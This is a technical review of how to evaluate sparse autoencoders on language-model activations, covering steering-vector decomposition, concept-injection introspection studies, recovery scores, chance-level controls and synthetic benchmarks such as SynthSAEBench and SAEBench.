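Researchers have passed many known vectors through frozen SAEs, mostly to interpret steering vectors. In 2024, Conmy and Nanda used SAEs for GPT-2 XL with 131,072 latents, most of them dead. They started with an existing "anger" vector, the activations before layer 20 on "Anger" minus those on "Calm". The SAE's most active latent on the last part of "Anger" made up 16% of the summed latent strengths and clearly responded to anger. Adding only that latent's decoder direction produced more angry vocabulary than adding the full vector, for the same damage to the model's predictions.

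Results were mixed for a "wedding" vector, the difference between activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Its SAE latents included ones for weddings, plurals and the word "constantly", but a vector built from hand-picked interpretable latents steered much worse than the original. Including the top few latents from the negative sentence helped a lot, although Conmy and Nanda couldn't explain why. Removing two directions that represented only the spaces used for padding improved the original vector.

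These experiments started from a known vector but had no known decomposition to check against. They could only test whether the SAE's version still steered the model. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, explained why the decompositions go wrong. They averaged activation differences over pairs of answers to make a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) at layer 14 of Gemma 2 2B. Then they put this vector through a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, and did the same with a vector of zeros:

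| Latent | Strength for corrigibility vector | Strength for zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The supposed interpretation of the steering vector was almost entirely what the SAE outputs for a zero vector. For an activation x, a latent computes w·x + e. Real activations have a large constant part, μ, and training sets e to cancel it, so w·μ + e is close to zero. A steering vector v is a difference between activations, so μ has already cancelled out, and e dominates the result, w·v + e. Scaling v by λ gives λ(w·v) + e, which still lacks w·μ.

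A hybrid test avoids this problem by adding the planted vector to a real activation. The reading, including the constant part, is w·x + a(w·u) + e, and the planted vector changes it by exactly a(w·u).

The second problem, negative coefficients, is harder to avoid. A steering vector can work by reducing a feature, but an SAE's latent strengths can't go below zero. Of the latents that fired on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2% fired more strongly on the negative side. For each of the six other behaviours Mayne and colleagues examined, roughly half of the 100 latents that differed most between the two sides also fired more strongly on the negative side.

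A negative coefficient can also appear as a positive one on the wrong latent. Latent 14004 fired on the negative answers, so the corrigibility vector points away from it. But latent 3517 has a cosine of −0.82 with latent 14004, so a vector of −1 along latent 14004 has a component of +0.82 along latent 3517. The SAE activated latent 3517, though that latent rarely fired on either kind of answer.

In a hybrid test, the result depends on the token. Suppose the planted vector subtracts 3 from a feature that the SAE represents well. On a token where the feature has strength 5, the latent correctly drops to 2. On a token where it has strength 1, the true value is −2 but the latent is 0, and part of the change is lost or appears on other latents. A newly trained SAE avoids this problem for a recurring vector because it can learn a separate latent for it, with a positive strength whichever way the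 vector points.

Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations separately and subtracting the latent strengths, which allows negative differences. The same approach suits planted vectors, by running the SAE on x and on x′ and subtracting the latent strengths.

Another remedy is to replace the encoder. In a note published with Conmy and Nanda's, Lewis Smith kept the trained dictionary but searched for the best sparse strengths separately for each activation, a method called inference-time optimization. It generally gave better results than the original encoders at the same sparsity. For planted features, this would help to distinguish directions missing from the dictionary from those the encoder fails to detect. If the search finds the planted feature but the encoder doesn't, the direction is in the dictionary.

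### The model as the detector

In concept injection, researchers also add known vectors to a running model, but they ask the model whether it notices. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made vectors for 50 random words by recording Claude models' activations on the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and subtracting the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, and then identify the concept.

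Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It usually didn't report weak vectors, and very strong ones made its output incoherent. Random vectors had to be longer to have any effect, and even then the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

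*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) later found that the reporting rate depends heavily on the model's training. Gemma 3 27B detected 10.8% of injections at one strength. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised this to 63.8%, but also raised false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The version without chat training couldn't tell injections from controls. Noticing an injection and naming its concept also relied on largely different mechanisms. A vector can therefore affect the model without the model reporting it.

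A "yes" can also be misleading, because an injection may make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey found no such shift in Opus 4.1's answers to unrelated questions, but *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that it explained the whole effect in small open models.

Asking the model where the vector was added avoids this bias. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions. Three open models picked the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% by chance. However, these tests used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a calibration run. With random directions of the same length, accuracy was below chance.

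In the nine-sentence test by Rubin and colleagues, though, OLMo 3 32B must have located random directions quite well. It picked the right sentence 89.6% of the time, and half of the trials used random directions, so it was right on at least 79% of those even if it made no mistakes on concept vectors. This is probably because the injected vector was four times as long as a typical activation and was added at the first layer. When the team added vectors of the same relative strength at layer 6, accuracy fell to 37.7%.

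An SAE test would use much weaker vectors. At a strength ratio of 3, the length of a planted vector in the middle of GPT-2 is a small fraction of the typical distance between two activations. A model would probably not report a random vector that small, even if an SAE trained on the same activations could recover it.

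## Scoring recovery when only the planted features are known

An SAE trained on activations with planted features may have thousands of latents, while perhaps 15 features are known. Most recovery scores were designed for fully synthetic data, where every feature is known. In a hybrid test, some of these scores work unchanged, some need adapting, and others are no longer meaningful.

### Scores for direction

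Let u₁ to u_P be the planted directions and d₁ to d_m the SAE's decoder directions, all of length 1. The 2022 toy-data experiments scored recovery by the average best-match cosine, known as the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS = (1/P) Σⱼ maxₗ cos(uⱼ, dₗ)

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also scored each true feature by its nearest latent. This method allows one latent to be the nearest match for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) rules that out by giving each feature a different latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso choose the pairing with the highest total similarity and average over the pairs. If π(j) is the latent paired with planted feature j,

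MCC = (1/P) Σⱼ |cos(uⱼ, d_π(j))|

This score is an average cosine, despite its name. Because it uses the absolute value of the cosine, a latent pointing exactly opposite to the planted vector counts as a perfect match. That is a mistake in a hybrid test with positive magnitudes, because latent strengths can't be negative and so such a latent can't write the planted vector. It is safer to keep the sign, as Delisle and Tan do when they compare latents across seeds.

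Recovery at a threshold τ is a simple count:

R(τ) = (number of planted features with maxₗ cos(uⱼ, dₗ) ≥ τ) / P

At τ = 0.7, a latent passes if at least about half of its squared length lies along the planted direction. At 0.9, it needs at least 81%. The count of recovered directions is easy to plot, but it doesn't show whether the misses were slightly wrong or completely wrong. For example, in one synthetic test that Lamsiyah and colleagues summarize, a TopK SAE's recovery at 0.9 was 98.4% when K was 20 and 24.2% when K was 30, and either kind of miss could account for the difference.

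### Scores for firing

For a planted feature and its matched latent, let H be the number of tokens where both are active, M the number where only the planted feature is active, and F the number where only the latent is active. Then

precision = H / (H + F)

recall = H / (H + M)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso pair each latent with its most similar true feature and average the scores. A hybrid test has to start from the planted features instead, because most latents have no known feature to match. Their uniqueness score doesn't work here for the same reason. It counts the different features that are the best match for at least one latent, then divides by the number of latents. With 15 planted features and 3,072 latents, even a perfect SAE couldn't score above 0.5%.

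Precision also depends on how often the planted feature fires. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of the tokens with the feature and 0.1% of the others. Its precision is 90% if the feature is present on 1% of tokens, but only 8% if it is present on 0.01%. When comparing features with different firing rates, it is better to report the false-alarm rate as well.

### An example in which the scores disagree

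Suppose an experimenter plants three features. The directions of the first two have a cosine of 0.6, and the third is at right angles to both. Each feature is active on 100 tokens, and no token contains more than one. The SAE has learned two relevant latents. Latent A lies halfway between the first two directions, and latent B lies along the third. The remaining latents are at right angles to all three directions. Latent A fires on all 200 tokens that contain either of the first two features, while latent B fires on only five of the 100 tokens that contain the third. Neither fires anywhere else.

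| Planted feature | Nearest latent | Cosine | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 2 | A | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The MMCS is 0.93, but the MCC is only 0.63 because A can be paired with just one of the first two features. The other is paired with a latent that has a cosine of 0 with it. Recovery is 100% at a threshold of 0.7 and 33% at 0.9. The average F1 is 0.48.

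These numbers are all correct. The SAE has merged two features and learned a third direction that it rarely uses, and detecting both problems requires at least one score for direction and one for firing. One reasonable rule would count a planted feature as recovered only if it has its own latent, with a signed cosine of at least 0.7 and an F1 above some minimum. The experimenter should set that rule before looking at the results.

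### Recall without precision

For a whole dictionary, recall is the share of true features that the SAE has found, and precision is the share of its latents that correspond to true features. A hybrid test can measure recall for the planted features, but not the dictionary's precision.

Suppose an SAE with 3,072 latents recovers 12 of 15 planted features, each with its own latent. Its recall on the planted features is 80%. The other 3,060 latents match no planted feature, but anywhere from none to all of them could match the model's own features, which are unknown. The SAE's precision could therefore be anywhere from 0.4% to 100%.

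Planting more features gives a better estimate of recall for features of that kind, but the background latents remain unlabelled. In fully synthetic data, the list of features is complete, so an unmatched latent is an error.

The firing precision of one matched latent can be measured, however, because the experimenter knows which tokens contain the planted feature and can count every hit and false alarm. Running the trained SAE on both versions of each token, x and x′, helps explain these hits and false alarms. If the latent already fires on x, the background is enough to activate it. If it fires on x′ but not on x, the planted vector caused it to fire.

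### The chance level

Even an SAE that has learned nothing about a planted direction will have some latent that points slightly towards it. The squared cosine between two random directions in d dimensions follows a Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2) distribution, which Delisle and Tan use to judge alignment with PC1. When d is large, the cosine itself is approximately normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

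The chance that such a variable exceeds t is roughly e^(−dt²/2). With N latents and two possible signs, there are 2N opportunities for a close match. Setting the expected number of matches to 1 gives

2N e^(−dt²/2) = 1, so t = √(2 ln(2N) / d)

For 3,072 latents in 768 dimensions, the formula gives √(2 × 8.72 / 768) ≈ 0.15, which slightly overstates the typical value. If the latents are treated as independent, the Beta distribution gives a median of 0.133 for the best absolute cosine and only a 5% chance that it exceeds 0.155. A dictionary of 131,072 latents raises the median only to about 0.16.

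Cosines of 0.7 and 0.3 with a random planted direction are therefore both too high to be chance matches, but 0.3 hardly counts as recovery. A cosine of 0.3 probably means that the SAE has mixed part of the planted direction into a latent for something else.

Real dictionaries can exceed the chance level if the planted directions are not uniformly random. Latents tend to point in directions along which the activations vary, and so do directions drawn from the activation covariance. If GPT-2's latents and the planted directions were both drawn from the covariance that remains after removing PC1, the best of 3,072 cosines would typically be at least 0.22. Delisle and Tan found direct evidence that latents cluster. In Pythia-6.9B, they compared the spaces spanned by the latents most aligned with PC1 in different training runs. The overlap, measured as an average squared cosine, was 0.27, compared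 with 0.03 for random spaces of the same size.

Concept vectors can produce much larger accidental matches. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared the latents of a published GPT-2 SAE with directions for 83 concepts, each calculated from eight prompts with the concept and eight without. A single latent was the nearest match for eight of the concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, with absolute cosines from 0.30 to 0.70. Writing the prompts from a shared template made such collisions more common, so part of the overlap may come from how the directions were built.

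### Sham directions

Sham directions measure the chance level without assuming anything about the dictionary. The experimenter never adds them to the activations, but draws and scores them in the same way as the planted directions, so the shams must come from the covariance if the planted directions do. To measure chance for the firing scores, the experimenter also gives each sham an invented firing record with the same rate and run lengths as a planted feature.

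Scoring sham directions requires no extra training, so the experimenter can use many of them. If none of 150 shams passes the threshold, the chance of a false match is probably below 2% (the 95% upper limit is about 3/150). If none of 10,000 passes, the limit falls to 0.03%. These limits apply to only one trained dictionary, so the experimenter still has to repeat the check in others.

The synthetic test in *SharedSAE* has a different kind of negative control. The method forces several models to share one set of latents, and it recovered the 512 planted concepts as well as matching each model's SAE separately did. Recovery collapsed in a control without sharing, which is good evidence that the score could detect a failure.

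### Paired runs and repeated seeds

To tell whether a latent near a planted direction would have existed anyway, the experimenter needs a second SAE trained on the unaltered activations, because a sham can't show this. The two SAEs should start from the same weights and train on the same tokens in the same order. For each planted feature, the experimenter can then subtract the best cosine in the unplanted SAE from the best cosine in the planted one. The best cosine in the unplanted SAE should be about 0.13 for a random direction, but it could easily be 0.9 for a direction taken from an earlier SAE.

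The zero-strength condition runs the whole planting procedure with every magnitude set to 0. The activations don't change, so the SAE should be identical to one trained without planting. If it isn't, there is an error in the code or the training is not exactly repeatable. Bal found that training with the same program and seeds gave slightly different results until all the calculations ran in a fixed order. Even then, one poorly trained SAE recovered 18 features on Linux and 19 on Windows, because one borderline case fell on different sides of a cut-off.

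The test needs more than one pair of runs because different seeds produce partly different dictionaries. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained five SAEs from scratch on the same stream of 500 million tokens, which separates the effect of the seed from that of the data. A hybrid test with this design would pair each of the five SAEs with one trained on activations without the planted features. The results should also distinguish a feature that all five SAEs miss from one that three of them recover.

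Uncertainty intervals also have to account for the seeds. Delisle and Tan first calculated an interval for the shared portion of GPT-2's 50 most important latents by resampling only the evaluation articles, and got 5.5% to 5.5%. When they trained ten SAEs and resampled both seeds and articles, the interval was 5.0% to 8.1%.

### Detection curves

The experimenter controls a planted feature's strength and firing rate, so recovery can be plotted against both. The natural plot is a grid with the strength ratio and firing rate on logarithmic axes, where each cell shows the share of features recovered. At each firing rate, the detection limit is the strength at which recovery reaches a chosen level, such as 50% or 90%.

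These invented results are for 40 planted features at each strength, all with a firing rate of 1%:

| Strength ratio | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 0 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 38 |

A logistic curve is a convenient way to join the points. If R is the share recovered and r the strength ratio,

ln(R / (1 − R)) = α + β log₂ r

and the 50% limit is the ratio at which the right-hand side is zero, r = 2^(−α/β). Here that is 5.7, with a 95% interval from 4.9 to 6.6. The 90% limit is 11.9, with an interval from 9.2 to 15.5. The zero-strength result has no place on a logarithmic axis, but it sets the floor. If 10% of the directions had passed at zero strength, the fitted curve would have to start from 10% instead of 0.

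These intervals assume that the 40 outcomes are independent, which is too optimistic because features planted in the same SAE share a seed and a background. Suppose each group of 40 came from four SAEs with ten planted features each, and outcomes within an SAE had a correlation of 0.2. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and the interval for the 50% limit would widen to 4.4–7.3. To account for this correlation, the experimenter can resample whole SAEs and refit the curve each time.

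The curve may not have this shape. It could level off below 100% if the SAE merges some features however strong they are, or fall at high strengths if the SAE splits a very large planted vector among several latents, as it does with PC1. It makes sense to look at the points before fitting a curve. If recovery never reaches 50%, the limit is above the highest strength tested.

How the limit changes with the firing rate may help explain what causes the limit. If the reconstruction loss determines which features an SAE learns, the limit should depend on pa², so the limiting magnitude should be proportional to 1/√p. By the average-latent yardstick for GPT-2, the limit would then rise from a strength ratio of about 5 at a firing rate of 1% to about 15 at 0.1%. If the limit stayed the same, the background's variation along the planted direction would be the more likely constraint.

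### Causal tests of matched latents

A latent can have the right direction but never fire. In an audit published in July 2026, Bal looked for such cases in a toy network that compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and matched each of the 22 features to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity.

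Bal then used inputs with only one feature active and recorded how often the matched latent fired. Bal also set the latent to zero and measured how much the network's output for that feature fell compared with the outputs for the others. In a separate test, Bal forced the latent on when the feature was absent. Two of the 22 matched latents (9%) never fired for their features in an SAE with k = 4, compared with 17 of 22 (77%) in a deliberately degraded SAE with k = 13.

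The paper's abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that had passed a cosine threshold of 0.9, but the detailed results don't support that. They list only one of the 17 as passing, with a cosine of 0.92, and SAEs with this setting recovered about 11% of the features on average. Most of the 17 were poor matches. When Bal repeated the experiment with exactly repeatable training, the degraded SAE recovered 18 of the 22 features at the 0.9 threshold, and three of those 18 (17%) never fired. The SAE with k = 4 again had two such features out of 22.

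Those five cases arose because the toy network had stored some features as opposite pairs, with cosines of about −1. The SAE learned one latent per pair, which fired for one member and pointed away from the other. Because Bal matched by absolute cosine, both members counted as recovered. Forcing the latent to a negative value could still produce the second feature in the output, but the SAE never gives latents negative values. Signed cosines would have rejected all five matches. The borderline feature that passed only on Windows had a different problem. Its latent had a cosine of 0.92 but was repeatedly left out of the k active latents.

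Bal also tried the method on the published GPT-2 SAE. Only seven of the 83 concepts passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matched latents never fired on its concept. With one case in seven, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 58%. The concept directions were estimates, so a latent that never fired on its concept might have matched a poor estimate.

For stored activations, the most useful causal test is to compare how strongly the matched latent fires on an activation x and on x′, the same activation with the feature planted. Setting the latent to zero in the reconstruction adds little, because this only removes the latent's firing strength times its decoder direction. Effects on the language model's output are informative only if the experimenter plants the feature in a running model, and even then the model may not use a random direction.

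### Knockoffs and false discoveries

Searching thousands of latents for one that correlates with a given label will always turn up some by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every candidate variable an artificial decoy. The decoys have the same correlations as the real variables but contain no extra information about the label.

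Enkhbayar used 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative and an SAE for Pythia-70M. From its 32,768 latents, the study kept the 512 with the highest average activation and made a knockoff for each. A sparse logistic regression then predicted the label from all 1,024 variables. Each latent's score was the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's:

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

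A latent with no real connection to the label is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many of the large positive ones are luck. The method selects every latent with a score of at least τ, where τ is the smallest cut-off t that satisfies

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 0.1, the study selected 129 latents at a cut-off of 0.158, so at most 11 latents had scores of −0.158 or lower. Under the method's assumptions, the expected share of false discoveries is at most 10%. That is an average over repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 could be false.

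The study concludes that about a quarter of the latents encode information relevant to sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlations. The second claim is too strong, because a latent can miss the cut-off when the sample is too small, and one unrelated to sentiment may still represent something else. The knockoffs also assume that the latents follow a normal distribution, although SAE latents are often exactly zero. The study used only one random seed.

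In a hybrid test, the label would be the planted feature's on/off record. Knockoffs could then find a group of latents that jointly represent the feature, which a search for the single nearest latent would miss. Some selected latents might not respond to the planted vector, though, because a latent that tracks only the background can improve the prediction by correcting another latent's activation. The experimenter could identify these latents by checking whether each selected latent changes between x and x′.

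The counting rule also works for directions, with shams as the decoys. If 12 of 15 planted directions and none of 15 shams pass the threshold, the estimated share of chance matches among the 12 is (1 + 0)/12, or about 8%. This estimate applies only to the planted features. Neither shams nor knockoffs can show how many of the other 3,060 latents are true features of the language model.

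## What fully synthetic tests found and what a real background adds

Three studies from 2026 used fully synthetic data to compare SAE designs and to check the scores researchers rely on in real models. They found serious problems, and a hybrid test could show which of these also occur in real activations.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to resemble a language model more closely than earlier toy data did. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on an average sample. Firing rates range from 40% for the most common features to 0.05% for the rarest. About two-thirds of the features form 128 trees. A child can fire only if its parent does, and only one of a parent's four children can fire at a time. The features also have weak random correlations.

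The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 15 to 45 active latents and five seeds per setting:

- Standard SAEs use ReLU and an L1 penalty.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the TopK limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.
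- Matryoshka SAEs also have to reconstruct the activation from only their first 128, 512 or 2,048 latents, which pushes general features into the early ones.
- Matching-pursuit SAEs have no separate encoder. They pick the latent that best matches the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat the process on what is left.

Matryoshka SAEs were best at recovering both the features' directions and when they fired, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but recovered features poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were about equal to each other in both recovery and reconstruction. This pattern held when the team varied the correlations, firing rates and depth of the trees, although standard SAEs recovered directions best when feature strengths varied widely.

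Most surprisingly, when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the variance explained rose for matching pursuit but fell for the other designs, even though matching pursuit's recovery got worse. They conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions. This is geometrically plausible because the best of 4,096 random directions accounts for about 5% of the squared length of an arbitrary vector in 256 dimensions, compared with 0.9% in 1,536 dimensions. A matching-pursuit SAE with 25 active latents has 25 chances to use such an overlap.

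### Whether the rankings hold on real activations

Tests on language models show a similar pattern. Matryoshka SAEs score well, and matching-pursuit SAEs score badly despite their good reconstruction. But those tests use indirect scores, so they can't confirm that the designs differ in how well they recover features.

A hybrid test could compare how well all five designs recover the same features planted in GPT-2 activations, with each design given the same average number of active latents. If matching pursuit had the lowest content FVU but recovered fewer planted features than BatchTopK, the synthetic finding would extend to a real background. If it recovered as many, the finding might depend on how SynthSAEBench arranges its features.

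The choice of planted features could determine the result for Matryoshka SAEs. Their design suits general features that have more specific features under them, so a test that plants each feature independently at random might miss their advantage. A fair test would also plant general features together with their more specific ones.

The real background could also change how the SAEs rank. SynthSAEBench matches the typical activation length in a late layer of Pythia-160M, but its generator doesn't produce values as massive as those Delisle and Tan found in that model's middle layers. Massive values might affect BatchTopK more than TopK, because a few tokens with them could take up many of the active latents allotted to a batch. Training SAEs on the planted activations with and without PC1 would show whether this happens.

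### Good reconstruction with few true features

The synthetic half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used simpler but much more crowded data. The data had 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active on each sample and no correlations between them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the data.

In the first version, every feature fired equally often. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. The paper suggests that TopK's strict limit on active latents in every sample leaves less room for alternative solutions.

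In the second version, firing rates ranged from about 6% of samples to one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

Reconstruction can look good when most features are missing because some features fire much more often than others. The most frequent 8% of features each fire on more than about 3% of samples and together produce slightly over half of the variance, so an SAE can get most of the way to 71% by learning only those.

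Crowding probably makes this test harsher than one on a real model would be. The cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbor is typically about 0.36, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The team also ran its four designs on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again came first, with an average best-match cosine of 0.64 at k = 20. Matryoshka came last, at 0.31, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had ranked it first among their designs. A ranking can therefore depend on the scores and training settings, which differed between the two studies, even when the data come from the same generator. Because of those differences, the results don't directly contradict each other.

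### Rare features and competition

Rare features might be even harder to find in a real model, because the SAE could use its latents on the model's own, more frequent features instead. To test this, an experimenter could plant features of equal magnitude, at firing rates from 3% to 0.001%, both in real activations with PC1 removed and in random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance. The two backgrounds would have the same variance along each planted direction, but only the real activations would contain other sparse features for the SAE to learn.

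If an SAE finds features that fire on 0.1% of tokens in the Gaussian background but misses them in the real one, the most likely cause would be competition from real features, and a larger dictionary should recover more of them. If the detection limits were the same in both backgrounds, competition would not explain the losses. In the synthetic study, the SAEs missed rare features despite having enough latents for all of them, so a shortage of latents can't be the only cause.

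### Partly random SAEs on real models

In the second half of the study, the team trained SAEs on real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, where the true features are unknown. They compared fully trained SAEs with three partly random versions. The frozen-decoder version kept its random decoder directions throughout training. The frozen-encoder version kept its random encoder directions and learned only thresholds and decoder directions. The soft-frozen-decoder version could adjust its decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

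These results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent to detect a concept, such as a language or a profession. The causal-editing score measures whether swapping latent strengths can change one fact about an entity, such as a city, without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
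|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic explanations of latents were also about as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). The paper concludes that its baselines match trained SAEs, so these scores can't show that an SAE has learned real features.

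"Match" slightly overstates the baselines' performance. No single baseline comes close to the fully trained SAEs on every score, because the frozen decoder is the best baseline on probing and the soft-frozen decoder is the best on editing. Across the three layers tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on variance explained. Some of the remaining ties may occur because a score hardly responds to SAE quality. On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and classified at chance, but still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

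The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point still has 36% of its squared length free to point elsewhere, so it can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target. Among 73,728 latents, the best-placed one could reach about 0.67. By the paper's calculation, a soft-frozen latent has practically no chance of lining up exactly with a given feature, but the SAE could still learn approximate versions of many features.

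Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowers that ceiling to about 0.4, but the probing score fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. Those results are harder to explain by blurred features, so the paper's main criticism of these scores seems right, even if its baselines are slightly more informed than their names suggest.

Planted features would help show whether the trained SAEs or the scores are at fault. An experimenter could train all four versions on the same planted activations. A frozen decoder can't learn a planted direction, so the fairest test would compare how well the best latent in each version tracks each planted feature's firing. If the fully trained SAE recovered most of the stronger planted features and the baselines didn't, it would clearly be learning something that the usual scores don't measure. If it did no better than the baselines, the pessimistic reading would be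 much more convincing.

The same experiment could test directly whether TopK recovers more real features than BatchTopK, if identical features were planted for both. The paper concludes that TopK's advantage on synthetic data was an artifact of the simple setup, because on real activations its partly random versions were about as good as the fully trained one. But this comparison used scores that the paper considers unreliable, and none of them measures recovery, so TopK may still recover more real features.

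### Which scores track recovery

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, took the scores themselves as the subject. The audit covers six scores from SAEBench, a standard suite of tests for SAEs on language models. To check them against the truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench data, using five designs with seven sparsity levels each, and built synthetic versions of three of the tests:

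- Sparse probing measures how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few latents.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one that has learned to identify doctors partly by gender. It turns off the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) turns off the latents most important for one class, such as one profession, and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.

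The table gives each score's rank correlation, across the 35 SAEs, with two measures of true quality: MCC for directions and F1 for firing.

| Score | Latents used or turned off | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single feature | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single feature | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
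| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best, although it did not clearly distinguish good SAEs from one another. With 16 latents, it was over 99% accurate on single features for almost every SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. TPP at its usual setting of 10 latents was unrelated to MCC and negatively related to F1. SCR looked reasonable at 10 latents, but it ranked a perfect SAE built from the true features below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

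Chanin uses a fairly generous standard, counting a score as valid if it tracks either the F1 or the MCC. The F1 usually fell as SAEs used more active latents, while the MCC held steady or rose. A score that depended mainly on the number of active latents could therefore correlate with the MCC without measuring quality. Comparing SAEs within each sparsity level would rule this out, but the audit has only five SAEs per level.

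Checks on real models also found problems with SCR and TPP. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and measured them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents turned off, both scores got worse as training went on. With 10 turned off, SCR got worse for two of the four SAEs. When the same SAE was evaluated with five random seeds, TPP scores at 10 latents had a relative spread of 39%, compared with 0.2% for a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets.

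In another check, Chanin took a published Gemma SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent wrote another latent's direction. Sparse probing stayed at 0.86 and the accuracy of automatic explanations stayed at 0.79. Both tests are among the most common, but they use only the encoder, so an SAE could do very well on them with every decoder direction wrong. The causal editing score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

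### Breaking a circular argument

The audit depends on SynthSAEBench being realistic enough that an SAE's quality on its data can stand in for its quality on a language model. But part of the evidence for that realism is that SynthSAEBench ranks SAE designs much as SAEBench does, so each benchmark is partly used to validate the other. The training and shuffling checks avoid this circularity because they used real models, but they can only show that a score is bad, not that a good-looking score tracks recovery.

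Planted features provide a measure of recovery on real activations that doesn't depend on either benchmark. An experimenter could train a few dozen SAEs of varying quality on planted Gemma-2-2B activations, then compare their planted recovery with their SAEBench scores. A clear positive correlation for sparse probing would support using it on real models, while a correlation near zero would suggest that its success on SynthSAEBench doesn't carry over to them. The estimate would be imprecise with few SAEs. With 35, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be consistent with a true correlation between about 0.2 and 0.7.

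A hybrid test could also cover automatic explanations, which the synthetic audit could not include because they need real text. The audit also left out causal editing, which needs a language model to edit. A hybrid test could cover causal editing only if the model used the planted features.

### Results that depend on the generator

Synthetic results can reverse when the experimenter changes an assumption that nobody can check in a real model. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (Xiao and Wilson, 2026) gives a clear example. It studies a model's readout, the final linear map from activations to output scores, which stretches some directions more than others. The synthetic data had 16 feature directions in eight dimensions, with two active at a time, and the readout stretched one direction 100 times as much as another.

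Undoing the stretching before training raised the average cosine with the true features from 0.50 to 0.84 when the researchers had created the features before the stretching, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they had created them afterward. The SAE did best in the coordinates in which the features were created. On three language models, the researchers could compare reconstruction, label detection and steering, but not recovery, because the true features were unknown.

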